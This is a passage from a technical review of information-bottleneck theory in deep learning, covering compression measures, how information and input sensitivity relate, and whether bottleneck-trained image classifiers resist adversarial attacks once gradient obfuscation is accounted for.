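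This compression is real because the noise is part of the network. It comes from clustering, in which the network maps inputs with the same label so close together that the noise obscures the differences between them. Goldfeld and colleagues found that some noisy networks compressed during training and others did not, and that in both cases I(X;Z) followed the degree of clustering. I(X;Z) could also fall and rise several times in one training run, which doesn't fit a single compression phase. Deterministic networks formed clusters too, and the binned estimate tracked the clustering. Earlier researchers had therefore observed a real change in the distances between activations in those networks, not a loss of information about the input.

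Clustering does not guarantee robustness, because it too describes only the data points, not the inputs between them. The neuron in the example forms its cluster by becoming ten times steeper at its threshold.

Networks whose activations take only a few values also have finite information, and Geiger reviews two such cases. Raj and colleagues restricted weights and activations to −1 and 1. Their layers gained information about the label and lost information about the input at the same time, with no separate compression phase. Nguyen and Choi used random binary units on the 4,096-pattern problem, which let them calculate the information exactly. Both I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) rose throughout training, and I(X;Z) did not fall even when they added a penalty modelled on the bottleneck objective. This is probably the cleanest test of the original claim because it uses the same task and requires no estimation,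 though networks of random binary units differ greatly from ordinary ones.

### Accurate networks that keep the input

The binned estimate barely changes in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional tanh network and found that the binned information stayed close to its maximum in every layer, even with two bins per neuron. One hundred neurons with two bins each have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, more than enough for every image in a data set of 10,000 to have its own.

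Geiger infers that convolutional layers behave like invertible functions on the data throughout training. Because such networks classify well, he concludes that a network can generalise without a minimal representation. Goldfeld and colleagues think convolutional networks do cluster their inputs, but that the high dimension prevents the estimator from detecting this. An estimate stuck at its maximum is consistent with either view, so Geiger's inference about invertibility is weaker than it sounds.

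Classifiers that are invertible by design, which Geiger also mentions, provide more convincing evidence. In an i-RevNet, for example, one can reconstruct the input from any representation before the last stage, so I(X;Z) can't have fallen up to that point. These networks classify images well, which shows that good accuracy doesn't require earlier layers to discard information. However, an invertible network may still be very sensitive to some input changes and barely sensitive to others.

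The recoverability scores that Spiridonov and colleagues published in 2026 compare layers of already trained networks. They do not show what changed during training, so they do not settle whether ordinary training compresses information about the input.

### A measure based on synergy

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, respond to these problems by replacing the quantity itself. Their measure uses synergy, the information that inputs carry about an output jointly but not separately. For N inputs they define it as

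Syn(X → Y) = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)],

where Xᵢ is one input and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Take two random bits, and let Y be 1 exactly when they differ (the XOR function). Neither bit alone says anything about Y, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. If Y simply copies the first bit, the synergy is 0.

Their generalised bottleneck replaces I(X;Z) with half the average of the bracketed terms. They calculate this quantity for a reweighted version of the network's output that emphasises correct predictions. "Compression" then means that single inputs, and sets of inputs with one left out, come to carry less information about the output. This quantity does not involve any hidden layer, so it can fall while I(X;Z) stays constant.

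With binned estimates, Westphal and colleagues found compression in small networks with all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, whereas the standard measure showed it only for tanh. They also found it in ResNets, a family of deep image classifiers, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set. But the results still depended on the estimator. With a noise-based estimator, they again found compression for all five activation functions, but the ResNet curves were uninterpretable. With a third estimator, which assumes a Gaussian relationship between the variables, compression in the small networks often reversed later in training, and the ResNet curves were again uninterpretable.

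A further problem with the ResNet result is that the estimate probably saturates, as it does for wide layers. Westphal and colleagues reduced each image to 50 numbers and sorted each number into one of 30 bins, using 5,000 images. Even with one number left out, almost every image probably has a unique combination of bins. The estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Y) would then equal the entropy of the binned output, however the network combines its inputs.

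Westphal and colleagues argue that synergy also makes a function less sensitive to noise, but one of their examples is evidence against this. The inputs are up to ten random bits, and a third of the time, noise sets one randomly chosen bit to 1. The most synergistic function they test is parity, the XOR of all the bits. Parity carries no information about the noise, while a function that copies the first bit carries a little. Westphal and colleagues take low information about the noise as a sign that the output changes slowly with the input, but parity changes whenever any single bit does. With ten bits, the noise changes the parity in 1 in 6 cases and the copied bit in 1 in 60.

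The noise turns as many parities from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0, so the overall distribution of outputs stays the same. The noise's effect is visible only when the clean input is held fixed, as in the bound by Barnes and Özgür. A measure that rewards synergy may therefore favour functions that are more sensitive to small changes.

On generalisation, Westphal and colleagues can cite *How does information bottleneck help deep learning?* (2023), in which Kawaguchi and colleagues relate I(X;Z) to bounds on the generalisation error. Robustness is a separate claim, and these bounds, like the earlier one from Tishby and Zaslavsky, do not cover perturbed inputs.

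Westphal and colleagues report one experiment with adversarial inputs. They trained tanh networks on a mixture of clean MNIST images and images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, at l-infinity strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. Training converged normally at the weakest strength and went poorly at the strongest. Their complexity term fell quickly where training succeeded and stayed high at strength 1.0, while the standard estimate of I(X;Z) barely differed among the three strengths. They interpret this as evidence that their term indicates adversarial vulnerability.

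A simpler reading is that the term indicates whether the network has learned the task. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a step of 1.0, clipped to that range, turns any pixel with a non-zero gradient completely black or white, whatever its original value. Testing the link with robustness would require applying the same attack to networks that are equally accurate on clean images but differ in compression.

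## How information can fall while sensitivity in one direction rises

For a linear layer with Gaussian noise, the singular values of the Jacobian determine both mutual information and sensitivity exactly. Mutual information depends on all the singular values, while worst-case sensitivity depends only on the largest. The layer can therefore lose information while becoming more sensitive in one direction.

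### Adding up the gains

Let X have independent coordinates, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Z = JX + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance s² in every direction.

With one input and one activation, Z = gX + noise, so Z has variance g² + s². For someone who knows X, only the noise variance s² is left. A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πev), and subtracting the two entropies gives

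I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + g²/s²).

*Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the same one-dimensional result. With more coordinates, one can rotate the input and output axes to line up with the singular directions of J. The rotation leaves the distributions of the input and the noise unchanged, and it splits the layer into independent channels, one for each singular value. The information in independent channels adds up, so

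I(X;Z) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + gᵢ²/s²).

*Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (2025) applies this formula to linearised parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

The table compares three layers with two inputs and two activations, all with s = 0.1.

| Gains | Sum of squared gains | I(X;Z), bits | Product of gains | Largest gain |
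|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 6.66 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 and 0.2 | 2 | 4.97 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.70 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Changing the gains from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.2) removes 1.69 bits and raises worst-case sensitivity by 40 per cent. Changing them to (0.5, 0.5) instead removes a similar amount, 1.96 bits, but halves worst-case sensitivity because the largest gain falls to 0.5.

This happens because information grows only logarithmically with gain. Raising one gain from 1 to 1.4 adds 0.48 bits, while lowering the other from 1 to 0.2 removes 2.17 bits. For a fixed sum of squared gains, information is highest when the gains are equal, so concentrating the response in one direction always reduces it. *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures* (2020) studies this kind of problem for linear networks with a limit on the sum of squared weights. For deep nonlinear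 networks, *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) finds that a lower bound on the information passed through the network is highest at dynamic isometry, where all the gains are close to one.

The noise level s determines how the information depends on the gains. When every gain is well above s, I(X;Z) is close to a constant plus the logarithm of the product of the gains, because the 1 in the formula hardly matters. Information compression is then almost the same as volume compression, which is why the layers with products of 0.28 and 0.25 have similar information. When every gain is well below s, I(X;Z) is close to Σgᵢ²/(2s²) nats, which depends only on the sum of squared gains and hence on the average response to random noise. If all the gains in the table were a hundred times smaller, changing (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.2) would lower the information by less than half a per cent. The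 information does not depend on the largest gain alone in either case.

### What a limit on information guarantees

No term in the sum can be negative, so the term for the largest gain can't exceed the total. Rearranging gives a ceiling on worst-case sensitivity:

g_max² ≤ s²(2^(2I) − 1).

For the layer with gains of 1.4 and 0.2, the ceiling on the largest gain is 3.14, more than twice the actual value. A layer reaches the ceiling only if all its other gains are zero. A layer with two directions and 4.97 bits can have a largest gain from 0.55, when the two gains are equal, to 3.14.

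So very strong compression at a fixed noise level does limit sensitivity. With s = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.17 at 1 bit and 0.04 at 0.1 bits. At 0.1 bits, an input step of length one moves Z by less than half the standard deviation of the noise. But a classifier can't compress this far and still be accurate. To identify one of ten equally common classes without error, Z must carry at least log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and at that level the ceiling is about 1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

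The ceiling is also of little use for wide layers, because information adds up over many weak directions. If each of 100 directions has a gain of 0.1 and carries half a bit, the total is 50 bits. The formula then allows a largest gain of about 10¹⁴, although the actual largest gain is 0.1.

It also requires the layer to be linear. A nonlinear unit, such as the soft threshold in the argument from Fisher information, can be extremely steep at one input and still carry no more than one bit.

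A network that adjusts its own noise can also compress without changing its gains. If the layer with gains of 1 and 1 raises the noise level s from 0.1 to 0.18, its information falls from 6.66 to 4.99 bits, while the noiseless part of its response doesn't change. So information can fall from 6.66 to about 5 bits while the largest gain rises, falls or stays the same.

### Sensitivity relative to the distance between classes

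The size of a gain means little on its own, because a later layer can rescale the activations. The effect on the prediction depends on how far Z moves relative to the distance between the classes in representation space.

Suppose two classes are centred on the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate. The layer multiplies each coordinate by its own gain to give activations z₁ and z₂. One classifier uses the sign of z₂, and the other uses the sign of z₂ + 0.5z₁, which gives some weight to the irrelevant activation z₁. The last two columns of the table give, for each classifier, the smallest input change in l2 norm that flips the prediction at a class centre when there is no noise.

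| Gains on coordinates 1 and 2 | Distance between centres in Z | Largest gain ÷ distance | Flip, using z₂ | Flip, using z₂ + 0.5z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1.4 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.27 |

The layers with gains of (0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.2) keep the same amount of information about X and have the same largest gain. If the classifier reads only z₂, they are also equally robust. With the classifier that gives some weight to z₁, a change of about 0.27 is enough to cause an error when the gains are (1.4, 0.2), because that layer amplifies the irrelevant coordinate seven times as much as the relevant one. Concentrated gain is therefore a risk when it lies in directions that do not separate the classes but that later layers still use.

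Noise also causes errors, even for the classifier that reads only z₂. With s = 0.1 and an input change of 0.5 towards the other class, this classifier is wrong 16 per cent of the time on the layer with gains of (1.4, 0.2), compared with 0.6 per cent on the layer with gains of (0.5, 0.5). The first layer's small gain of 0.2 leaves the classes too close together relative to the noise.

Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, also measure the spread within classes relative to the distance between them. For each pair of classes, they add the variances of the activations within the two classes and divide the sum by the squared distance between the class centres. A low average over all pairs means the classes form tight, well-separated clusters. Multiplying every activation by ten does not change this average.

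They compared this measure with mutual information in about 500 trained models, most of them image classifiers. All the models were noisy, which keeps the information finite. Some learned how much noise to add to each representation, while others multiplied their activations by random numbers of fixed variance. Lower information usually went with looser clusters. On training data, the rank correlation between information and the clustering measure was −0.75 in the networks that learned their noise levels and −0.46 in those with fixed noise variance.

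Goldfeld and colleagues saw the opposite in noisy networks during training, where information fell as clusters tightened. Learned noise explains only part of the difference. Adding noise lowers information and spreads the clusters out, but the correlation was also negative with fixed noise. The sign also varied across fixed-noise configurations, three of which gave correlations of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. Adilova and colleagues suspect that how well a network generalises affects both quantities, and they caution that the results depend on their estimators of mutual information.

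### From flat minima to input sensitivity

The linear calculation shows which combinations of information and sensitivity are possible, but not which of them training produces. One approach to that question starts from the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) points out that sharpness has no single definition. A common measure, written S here, is the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights), which sums the curvature over all weight directions. A minimum with low S is called flat.

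Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, connect this curvature in the weights to sensitivity to the input. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Changing x by a small amount e changes the product Wx by We, but a small change in W can produce exactly the same effect. If the output barely responds to small changes in the weights, it therefore can't respond much to small changes in the input, unless W is large or x is small. For an output f,

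‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖.

If the network fits every training example exactly and the loss is half the mean squared error, S equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. The average squared input gradient on the training data is then at most S‖W‖² divided by the smallest ‖x‖² in the data.

Ma and Ying also explain why stochastic gradient descent tends to find flat minima. Near a minimum with curvature a, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If ηa is above 2, that distance grows and training leaves the minimum. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out minima with a curvature above 20. Batch-to-batch fluctuations make the condition stricter, so large learning rates and small batches favour flatter minima. Ma and Ying ran experiments with a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small images of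 clothing) and VGG-11 (an 11-layer convolutional network) on CIFAR-10. Large learning rates and small batches produced smaller gradients with respect to both weights and inputs, and the two gradients were strongly correlated.

A network with two weights shows how loose the bound can be. Let the output be w₂w₁x, with a single training example at x = 2 and a target of 3.

| | w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0.5 | w₁ = 0.3, w₂ = 5 |
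|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity to x | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sharpness S | 37 | 100.4 |
| Ceiling on sensitivity | 9.1 | 1.5 |

Both networks compute 1.5x, but the second is almost three times as sharp and has a lower ceiling on sensitivity. With w₁ = 3, the second weight contributes 36 of the 37 units of sharpness, and the bound includes these 36 units even though they have nothing to do with the first layer. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) points out that both the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian have this scaling problem. It instead uses relative flatness, which combines the curvature with the sizes of the weights.

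### Volume and the largest gain in trained networks

Chen and colleagues extended the argument to networks with several outputs. They measured maximum local sensitivity, the product of the singular values gᵢ (which they call the local volumetric ratio), and local dimensionality, (Σgᵢ²)² / Σgᵢ⁴. Local dimensionality equals the number of directions if all the singular values are equal, and 1 if only one is non-zero.

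Local dimensionality is 2 for both the gains (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and 1.04 for (1.4, 0.2). It therefore reflects how concentrated the gains are in one direction, but not how strong they are overall.

Sharpness gives an upper bound on both maximum local sensitivity and volume. For maximum local sensitivity, the bound is

average g_max ≤ ‖W‖₂ · r · √S,

where ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value of the first layer's weights and r is the root mean square of 1/‖x‖ over the training inputs. The bound on volume uses the fact that, for a given sum of squared gains, the product is highest when all N gains are equal:

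g₁g₂…g_N ≤ (Σgᵢ² / N)^(N/2).

For the gains (1.4, 0.2), the right-hand side is 1 and the product is 0.28. If any gain falls to zero, so does the product, however large the largest gain is. Local dimensionality has no corresponding bound, and it doesn't change when all the gains are multiplied by the same factor.

These bounds apply to the network's output. Extending them to a hidden layer requires dividing by the smallest gain from that layer to the output, which is zero whenever the layer has more units than the network has outputs. For a 128-unit layer in a ten-class classifier, sharpness therefore gives no limit on the sensitivity of the representation.

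In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-11 on two CIFAR-10 classes, so that it quickly reached near-zero training error, and then kept training it. They varied the learning rate between 0.05 and 0.2 and the batch size between 8 and 32. On the training images, sharpness, volume and maximum local sensitivity fell together during this second phase, and larger learning rates and smaller batches led to lower sharpness and stronger compression. With a batch size of 32, however, volume kept falling after sharpness had levelled off, so something besides sharpness must also reduce volume. Local dimensionality fell as the loss approached zero, but then behaved unpredictably.

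The results differed on the test images. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 20, volume fell during training much as it did on the training images, but sharpness and maximum local sensitivity rose. The largest gain grew while the product of all the gains shrank, as in the change from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.2). Rescaling is unlikely to explain this, because the squared-error loss pulls the outputs towards fixed targets and so keeps the classes about the same distance apart. Sharpness was higher still on misclassified test images, and volume shrank less on them.

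This is direct evidence that volume and worst-case sensitivity can move in opposite directions in a trained network. It comes from new images, the inputs an attacker would normally perturb. But it covers one architecture and one combination of training settings on a two-class problem, and it concerns the network's output. The experiment did not estimate mutual information or measure robust accuracy.

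Chen and colleagues trained 100 VGG-11 networks and 100 LeNets (small convolutional networks) on CIFAR-10, and 100 four-layer fully connected networks on FashionMNIST, varying the learning rate, batch size and random starting weights. Across the networks in each group, sharpness correlated positively with maximum local sensitivity and with the logarithm of volume. Its correlation with local dimensionality was weaker.

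The sharpness bound itself did less well. Among the fully connected networks, it correlated negatively with the sensitivity it bounds, so networks with a higher bound tended to be less sensitive. Most of the slack came from counting the curvature of every layer, as in the two-weight example. A version that used only the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights correlated positively. The paper also proposes summing the output's sensitivities to the input of each layer, and its bound on this sum correlated positively with the sum in every group.

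They also analysed 181 pretrained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Because of the models' size, they had to approximate sharpness by the rise in loss after adding random noise to each weight in proportion to the weight's size. To approximate sensitivity, they searched for the input change that moved the output furthest relative to the change's length, then scaled the result by the size of the input. Models with lower sharpness generally had lower sensitivity, with exceptions among the MobileViT and FastViT families. The correlation disappeared without the adjustments for scale.

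Chen and colleagues conclude that sharpness directly determines how compressed a representation is, but their evidence doesn't support that. Their upper bound on volume is too loose to determine the volume itself. The correlations may arise because learning rate and batch size affect sharpness and sensitivity separately. A test for a causal effect would have to change sharpness while holding the other training settings fixed. Even that might not be enough, because in the two-weight network, sharpness nearly triples without any change in the function the network computes.

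## Networks trained with an information penalty and tested under attack

A more direct way to test the bottleneck argument for robustness is to add a penalty on I(X;Z) to the training loss and attack the resulting network. If the argument is right, a stronger penalty should give a network that withstands larger perturbations. Experiments published between 2016 and 2020 seemed to show this, but much of the gain then disappeared under stronger attacks.

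### The variational information bottleneck

To train with such a penalty, one needs a version of I(X;Z) that one can compute and differentiate. The difficulty is that I(X;Z) depends on p(z), the distribution of the representation over all possible inputs, which is out of reach for a deep network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational information bottleneck*, replace p(z) with a fixed reference distribution r(z), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. One training step on an MNIST digit then goes as follows:

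1. An encoder network turns the image x into 256 means μ(x) and 256 standard deviations σ(x).
2. The algorithm draws 256 independent standard normal numbers ε and computes z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, coordinate by coordinate.
3. A linear layer followed by a softmax turns z into class probabilities q(y|z).
4. The loss is −log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x) || r(z)).
5. Gradient descent updates both networks. The randomness comes only from ε, which has no trainable parameters, so gradients can pass through μ and σ as usual.

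At test time, the network averages its class probabilities over 12 draws of z.

For each coordinate, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the coordinate carries no information about the image. When μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. Averaged over inputs, the penalty equals I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) || r(z)), so it is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and keeping it low keeps I(X;Z) low. Here β multiplies the compression term, so a large β means strong compression, the reverse of the original bottleneck's convention.

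On clean MNIST images, the penalty reduced test error slightly, from 1.38 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design to 1.13 per cent at β = 0.001. Results were best when the penalty was between 10 and 100 bits. Above a β of about 0.01, error rose sharply because Z could no longer carry the 3.32 bits needed to distinguish ten digits.

### A reference distribution for each class

Using a single reference distribution for all inputs makes the penalty larger than it should be. Suppose Z has one coordinate with noise variance 1, and two equally common classes have means of −2 and 2. The penalty is then 2 nats for every input, although Z carries at most 0.69 nats about the input. Training can reduce the penalty by moving both class means towards zero, which also moves them closer together.

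The conditional entropy bottleneck removes this pressure. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) give each class its own reference distribution q(z|y), with a mean μ_y learned during training. In the example, learned means of −2 and 2 bring the penalty to zero. The penalty is an upper bound on I(X;Z|Y), the information Z contains about the input beyond what the label provides. Because I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), the trade-off is the same as in the original bottleneck, but the weight is scaled differently and the bound is tighter.

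Fischer and Alemi also simplify the encoder. An ordinary network produces a list of activations f(x), and training adds Gaussian noise ε of variance 1 to each. Averaged over the noise, the loss is

E[−log q(y | f(x) + ε)] + e^(−ρ) · ½‖f(x) − μ_y‖².

The last term pulls each training image towards the centre of its class. The weight is 1 at ρ = 0 and 0.007 at ρ = 5, so lower ρ means stronger compression. The noise is switched off at test time, so the network under attack is deterministic.

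Both losses are computed only at the training inputs, so a decision boundary can lie very close to an image without increasing either loss, as in the example of the two thresholds.

### The gains first reported

Alemi and colleagues did no adversarial training. They attacked networks on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method and a stronger method by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest l2 perturbation that changes the predicted label. Under the l2 attack, ordinary networks and networks trained with dropout (random removal of activations during training) got every image wrong, while the bottleneck networks kept significantly higher accuracy over a broad range of β.

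The bottleneck networks also resisted the l2 attack when β was close to zero, which should have raised doubts that compression explains their robustness. At that setting there is almost no penalty on information, and training shrinks the noise until the network is nearly deterministic, so compression cannot account for the robustness that remains. Alemi and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the classifier, which is approximately quadratic rather than linear.

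The ImageNet experiment used a bottleneck trained on features from a pretrained network. With β = 0.01, the representation kept about 45 bits per image and accuracy was 80.1 per cent, compared with 78.8 per cent for a deterministic version. A targeted attack then tried to make each network classify 30 images, all correctly classified beforehand, as "soccer ball". It succeeded on all 30 with the deterministic version but on only 17 with the bottleneck network. The bottleneck network still misclassified the other 13 as something else, so its robust accuracy on these images was zero. Attacking it did require larger perturbations, with an average l2 size of 43, compared with 6 for the deterministic version and 14 for the original pretrained network.

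Fischer and Alemi made a stronger claim, that bottleneck networks could resist attacks better than adversarially trained ones. They trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at different values of ρ and attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Under an l-infinity attack of 8/255, many of these networks were more accurate than one that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained against the same kind of attack. Under an l2 attack, accuracy was over 80 per cent for the bottleneck networks, 45.7 per cent for the adversarially trained network, and 66 per cent for an ordinary deterministic network. On clean images, it was about 94 or 95 per cent for the bottleneck networks and 87.3 per cent for the adversarially trained one.

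Fischer and Alemi take the l2 comparison as evidence that adversarial training does not carry over to new attacks. But 66 per cent accuracy is oddly high for an undefended network, and may mean that the attack was weak against networks of this kind. The results also depended on removing batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using batch statistics. Bottleneck networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10 per cent accuracy under the l-infinity attack.

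The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet with and without the bottleneck. Each attack took ten steps to try to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong label, with an l-infinity limit of 16/255. The last column is the average accuracy over 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as blur, noise and fog, each at five strengths.

| Network | Clean | l2 attack | l-infinity attack | Damaged images |
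|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-50, bottleneck | 77.2 | 19.8 | 9.0 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-152 (double width), ordinary | 79.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 54.5 |
| ResNet-152 (double width), bottleneck | 80.7 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 58.2 |

The gain on damaged images is the most trustworthy result in the table, because the test doesn't depend on an attacker finding those images by following gradients. The gain is about four points, and higher clean accuracy explains part of it. It is evidence of lower average sensitivity, but it provides little evidence about the worst case.

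### Gradient obfuscation

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. If the gradient is zero, erratic or misleading, the attack can fail even though a damaging perturbation exists within the allowed size. This problem, called gradient obfuscation, makes a network look more robust than it is.

Saturation is one common cause. In the two-class case, when the score of the correct class exceeds the other by a margin m, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). At a margin of 5, this is about 0.007. At a margin of 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, and the computed gradient becomes zero. The attack then stops changing the input, however close the decision boundary is.

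Random restarts are a simple check in which the attacker begins from many random points within the budget, and an input counts as robust only if every attempt fails. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, an input survives one attempt 90 per cent of the time, ten attempts 35 per cent, and 50 attempts 0.5 per cent. Extra restarts usually make little difference on a smooth loss surface. A large drop in the share of inputs that survive means that a single attempt measured robustness poorly.

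*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020), where Fischer introduced the method, does address gradient masking. It describes attacking a strongly compressed network with perturbations computed on two other networks, a weakly compressed bottleneck network and an adversarially trained one. The strongly compressed network resisted these transferred attacks even better than direct ones, and the paper concludes that it was not masking its gradients.

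A transferred attack that works better than a direct one is a sign of obfuscation, but a transferred attack that fails doesn't rule it out. The attack may fail because the two networks can be sensitive to changes in different directions. The weakly compressed network may also have had misleading gradients, which would have made the perturbations computed on it ineffective.

### The re-evaluation of 2021

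In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021), Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues repeated both lines of work with stronger attacks.

The MNIST experiments followed the 2016 design, with ten networks trained at each value of β. Against the fast gradient sign method, the bottleneck networks again did far better than the deterministic ones. But some stayed above 10 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which shows that the single-step attack failed to find effective perturbations that existed. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same solid grey and leave the classifier guessing among ten digits.

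They then attacked networks with β = 0.01, the best setting against the single-step attack, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.2. As they added restarts, robust accuracy fell to zero. At the smaller budget of 0.1, with enough restarts, the bottleneck networks were less accurate under attack than the undefended baseline.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a smaller residual network than Fischer and Alemi's, trained with the conditional bottleneck and without adversarial training. Under the 20-step attack with one random start, even some of the deterministic networks exceeded the 45.8 per cent accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Those deterministic networks had no defence, so the result is stronger evidence that the attack was weak than that any of the networks were robust.

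The strongest test combined three attacks at a budget of 8/255:

- 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss, with 5 restarts.
- 100 steps on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which is less prone to saturation, with 5 restarts.
- 200 steps on the margin between the correct class and each of the others, with 10 restarts.

The deterministic networks all fell to zero, while the best conditional-bottleneck network, at ρ = 2, kept 15.8 per cent. Results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seed, and Korshunova and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suggest poor starting weights and the difficulty of training bottleneck networks as possible causes, and think imperfect attacks may explain part of the spread. The comparison also leaves out runs that collapsed to chance, most of which were under the strongest compression.

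Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss of their best network around several test images. The loss was flat over large areas, whereas adversarially trained networks typically have smooth slopes. This flatness explains why attacks on the cross-entropy loss did badly. The plots also suggested that the network might be robust to much smaller perturbations. Korshunova and colleagues also cite work by Cemgil and colleagues, who attributed poor robustness in autoencoders to an objective that does not control how the encoder behaves away from the training data.

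### What the toy problems add

Obfuscation makes image classifiers hard to interpret, so Korshunova and colleagues also built a problem with two input features. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature x₁ always has the same sign as y, and its magnitude is uniform between 0 and 10. The feature x₂ has the same sign as y 90 per cent of the time, and its magnitude is uniform between 0 and 1.

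The sign of x₁ takes one bit and always gives the correct label, so it is an optimal bottleneck representation, and no change to x₂ can affect it. But a simple classifier trained with the variational bottleneck also used x₂, and an attacker could fool it by shifting x₂ by 1 in the direction opposite to the label.

For example, a classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 5x₂ has a calculated accuracy of 97.5 per cent on clean inputs, but shifting x₂ by 1 lowers this to 70 per cent. The shift changes the score by 5, which is enough to outweigh x₁ in many cases.

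Korshunova and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure without settling on one: stochastic gradient descent, the approximate objective and the competition between its two terms. The noise in Z may also contribute. When x₁ is close to zero, noise can hide its sign, so x₂ offers useful extra evidence. A trained network that uses x₂ is not the ideal one from the theory, so this failure is in addition to the theoretical gap between information and sensitivity.

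A second toy problem, taken from Tsipras and colleagues, favours the bottleneck. One feature equals the label y with probability 0.95, and 100 others are Gaussian with mean 0.3y and variance 1. Averaging the 100 weak features gives 99.9 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each by 0.6 reverses all their means and brings accuracy close to zero. Compression should favour the single strong feature. The bottleneck network appeared more robust when it drew random samples of Z at test time, but not when this noise was switched off.

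Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottleneck networks are more robust than an undefended network, which seems fair. On MNIST, the evidence is against any gain. On CIFAR-10, a few networks kept some accuracy under attack where the baseline kept none. However, the 15.8 per cent accuracy is an upper limit from one favourable seed, and it is about a third of the accuracy reported for adversarial training under a weaker attack.

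### Why a checklist is not enough for noisy networks

Researchers commonly look for warning signs of obfuscation, such as a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one, a transferred attack that beats a direct one, accuracy above chance at an enormous perturbation budget, and accuracy that keeps falling as the attack gets more restarts. Any of these is good evidence of a problem, but their absence is weaker evidence that the robustness is real, especially if the network uses randomness at test time.

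An attacker wants to raise a noisy network's average loss, but each gradient comes from a single draw of the noise. Suppose that, for one pixel, the single-draw gradient has a standard deviation ten times the size of its mean. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign will then push that pixel in the right direction 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging over 12 draws raises this to 64 per cent, and averaging over 100 draws raises it to 84 per cent.

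An attack that uses too few draws per gradient can pass every check on the list even though it overestimates robust accuracy at the budget of interest. Several noisy steps still beat one, a direct attack can still beat a transferred one, and a very large budget still brings accuracy down to chance. More restarts may change little, because the same noise hampers each one. Increasing the number of draws per gradient until accuracy stops falling is a useful additional check.

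Switching the noise off gives clean gradients but also changes the network. Alemi and colleagues found that this made no noticeable difference on MNIST, while Korshunova and colleagues found that it did. Perturbations computed with the noise off therefore need retesting with it on.

Tests of stochastic networks also need a clear definition of a successful attack. Suppose that a perturbed image causes an error in 30 per cent of draws. A test that uses a single draw will count the network as robust to that image 70 per cent of the time. If an attacker can submit the image ten times, with fresh noise each time, the chance of at least one error is 97 per cent.

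Obfuscation can also occur without noise at test time. Fischer and Alemi's networks were deterministic when attacked, but training with noise can still push the class scores so far apart that noise rarely changes the answer. These large margins produce the saturation described earlier.

### Adding sensitivity or dependence to the penalty

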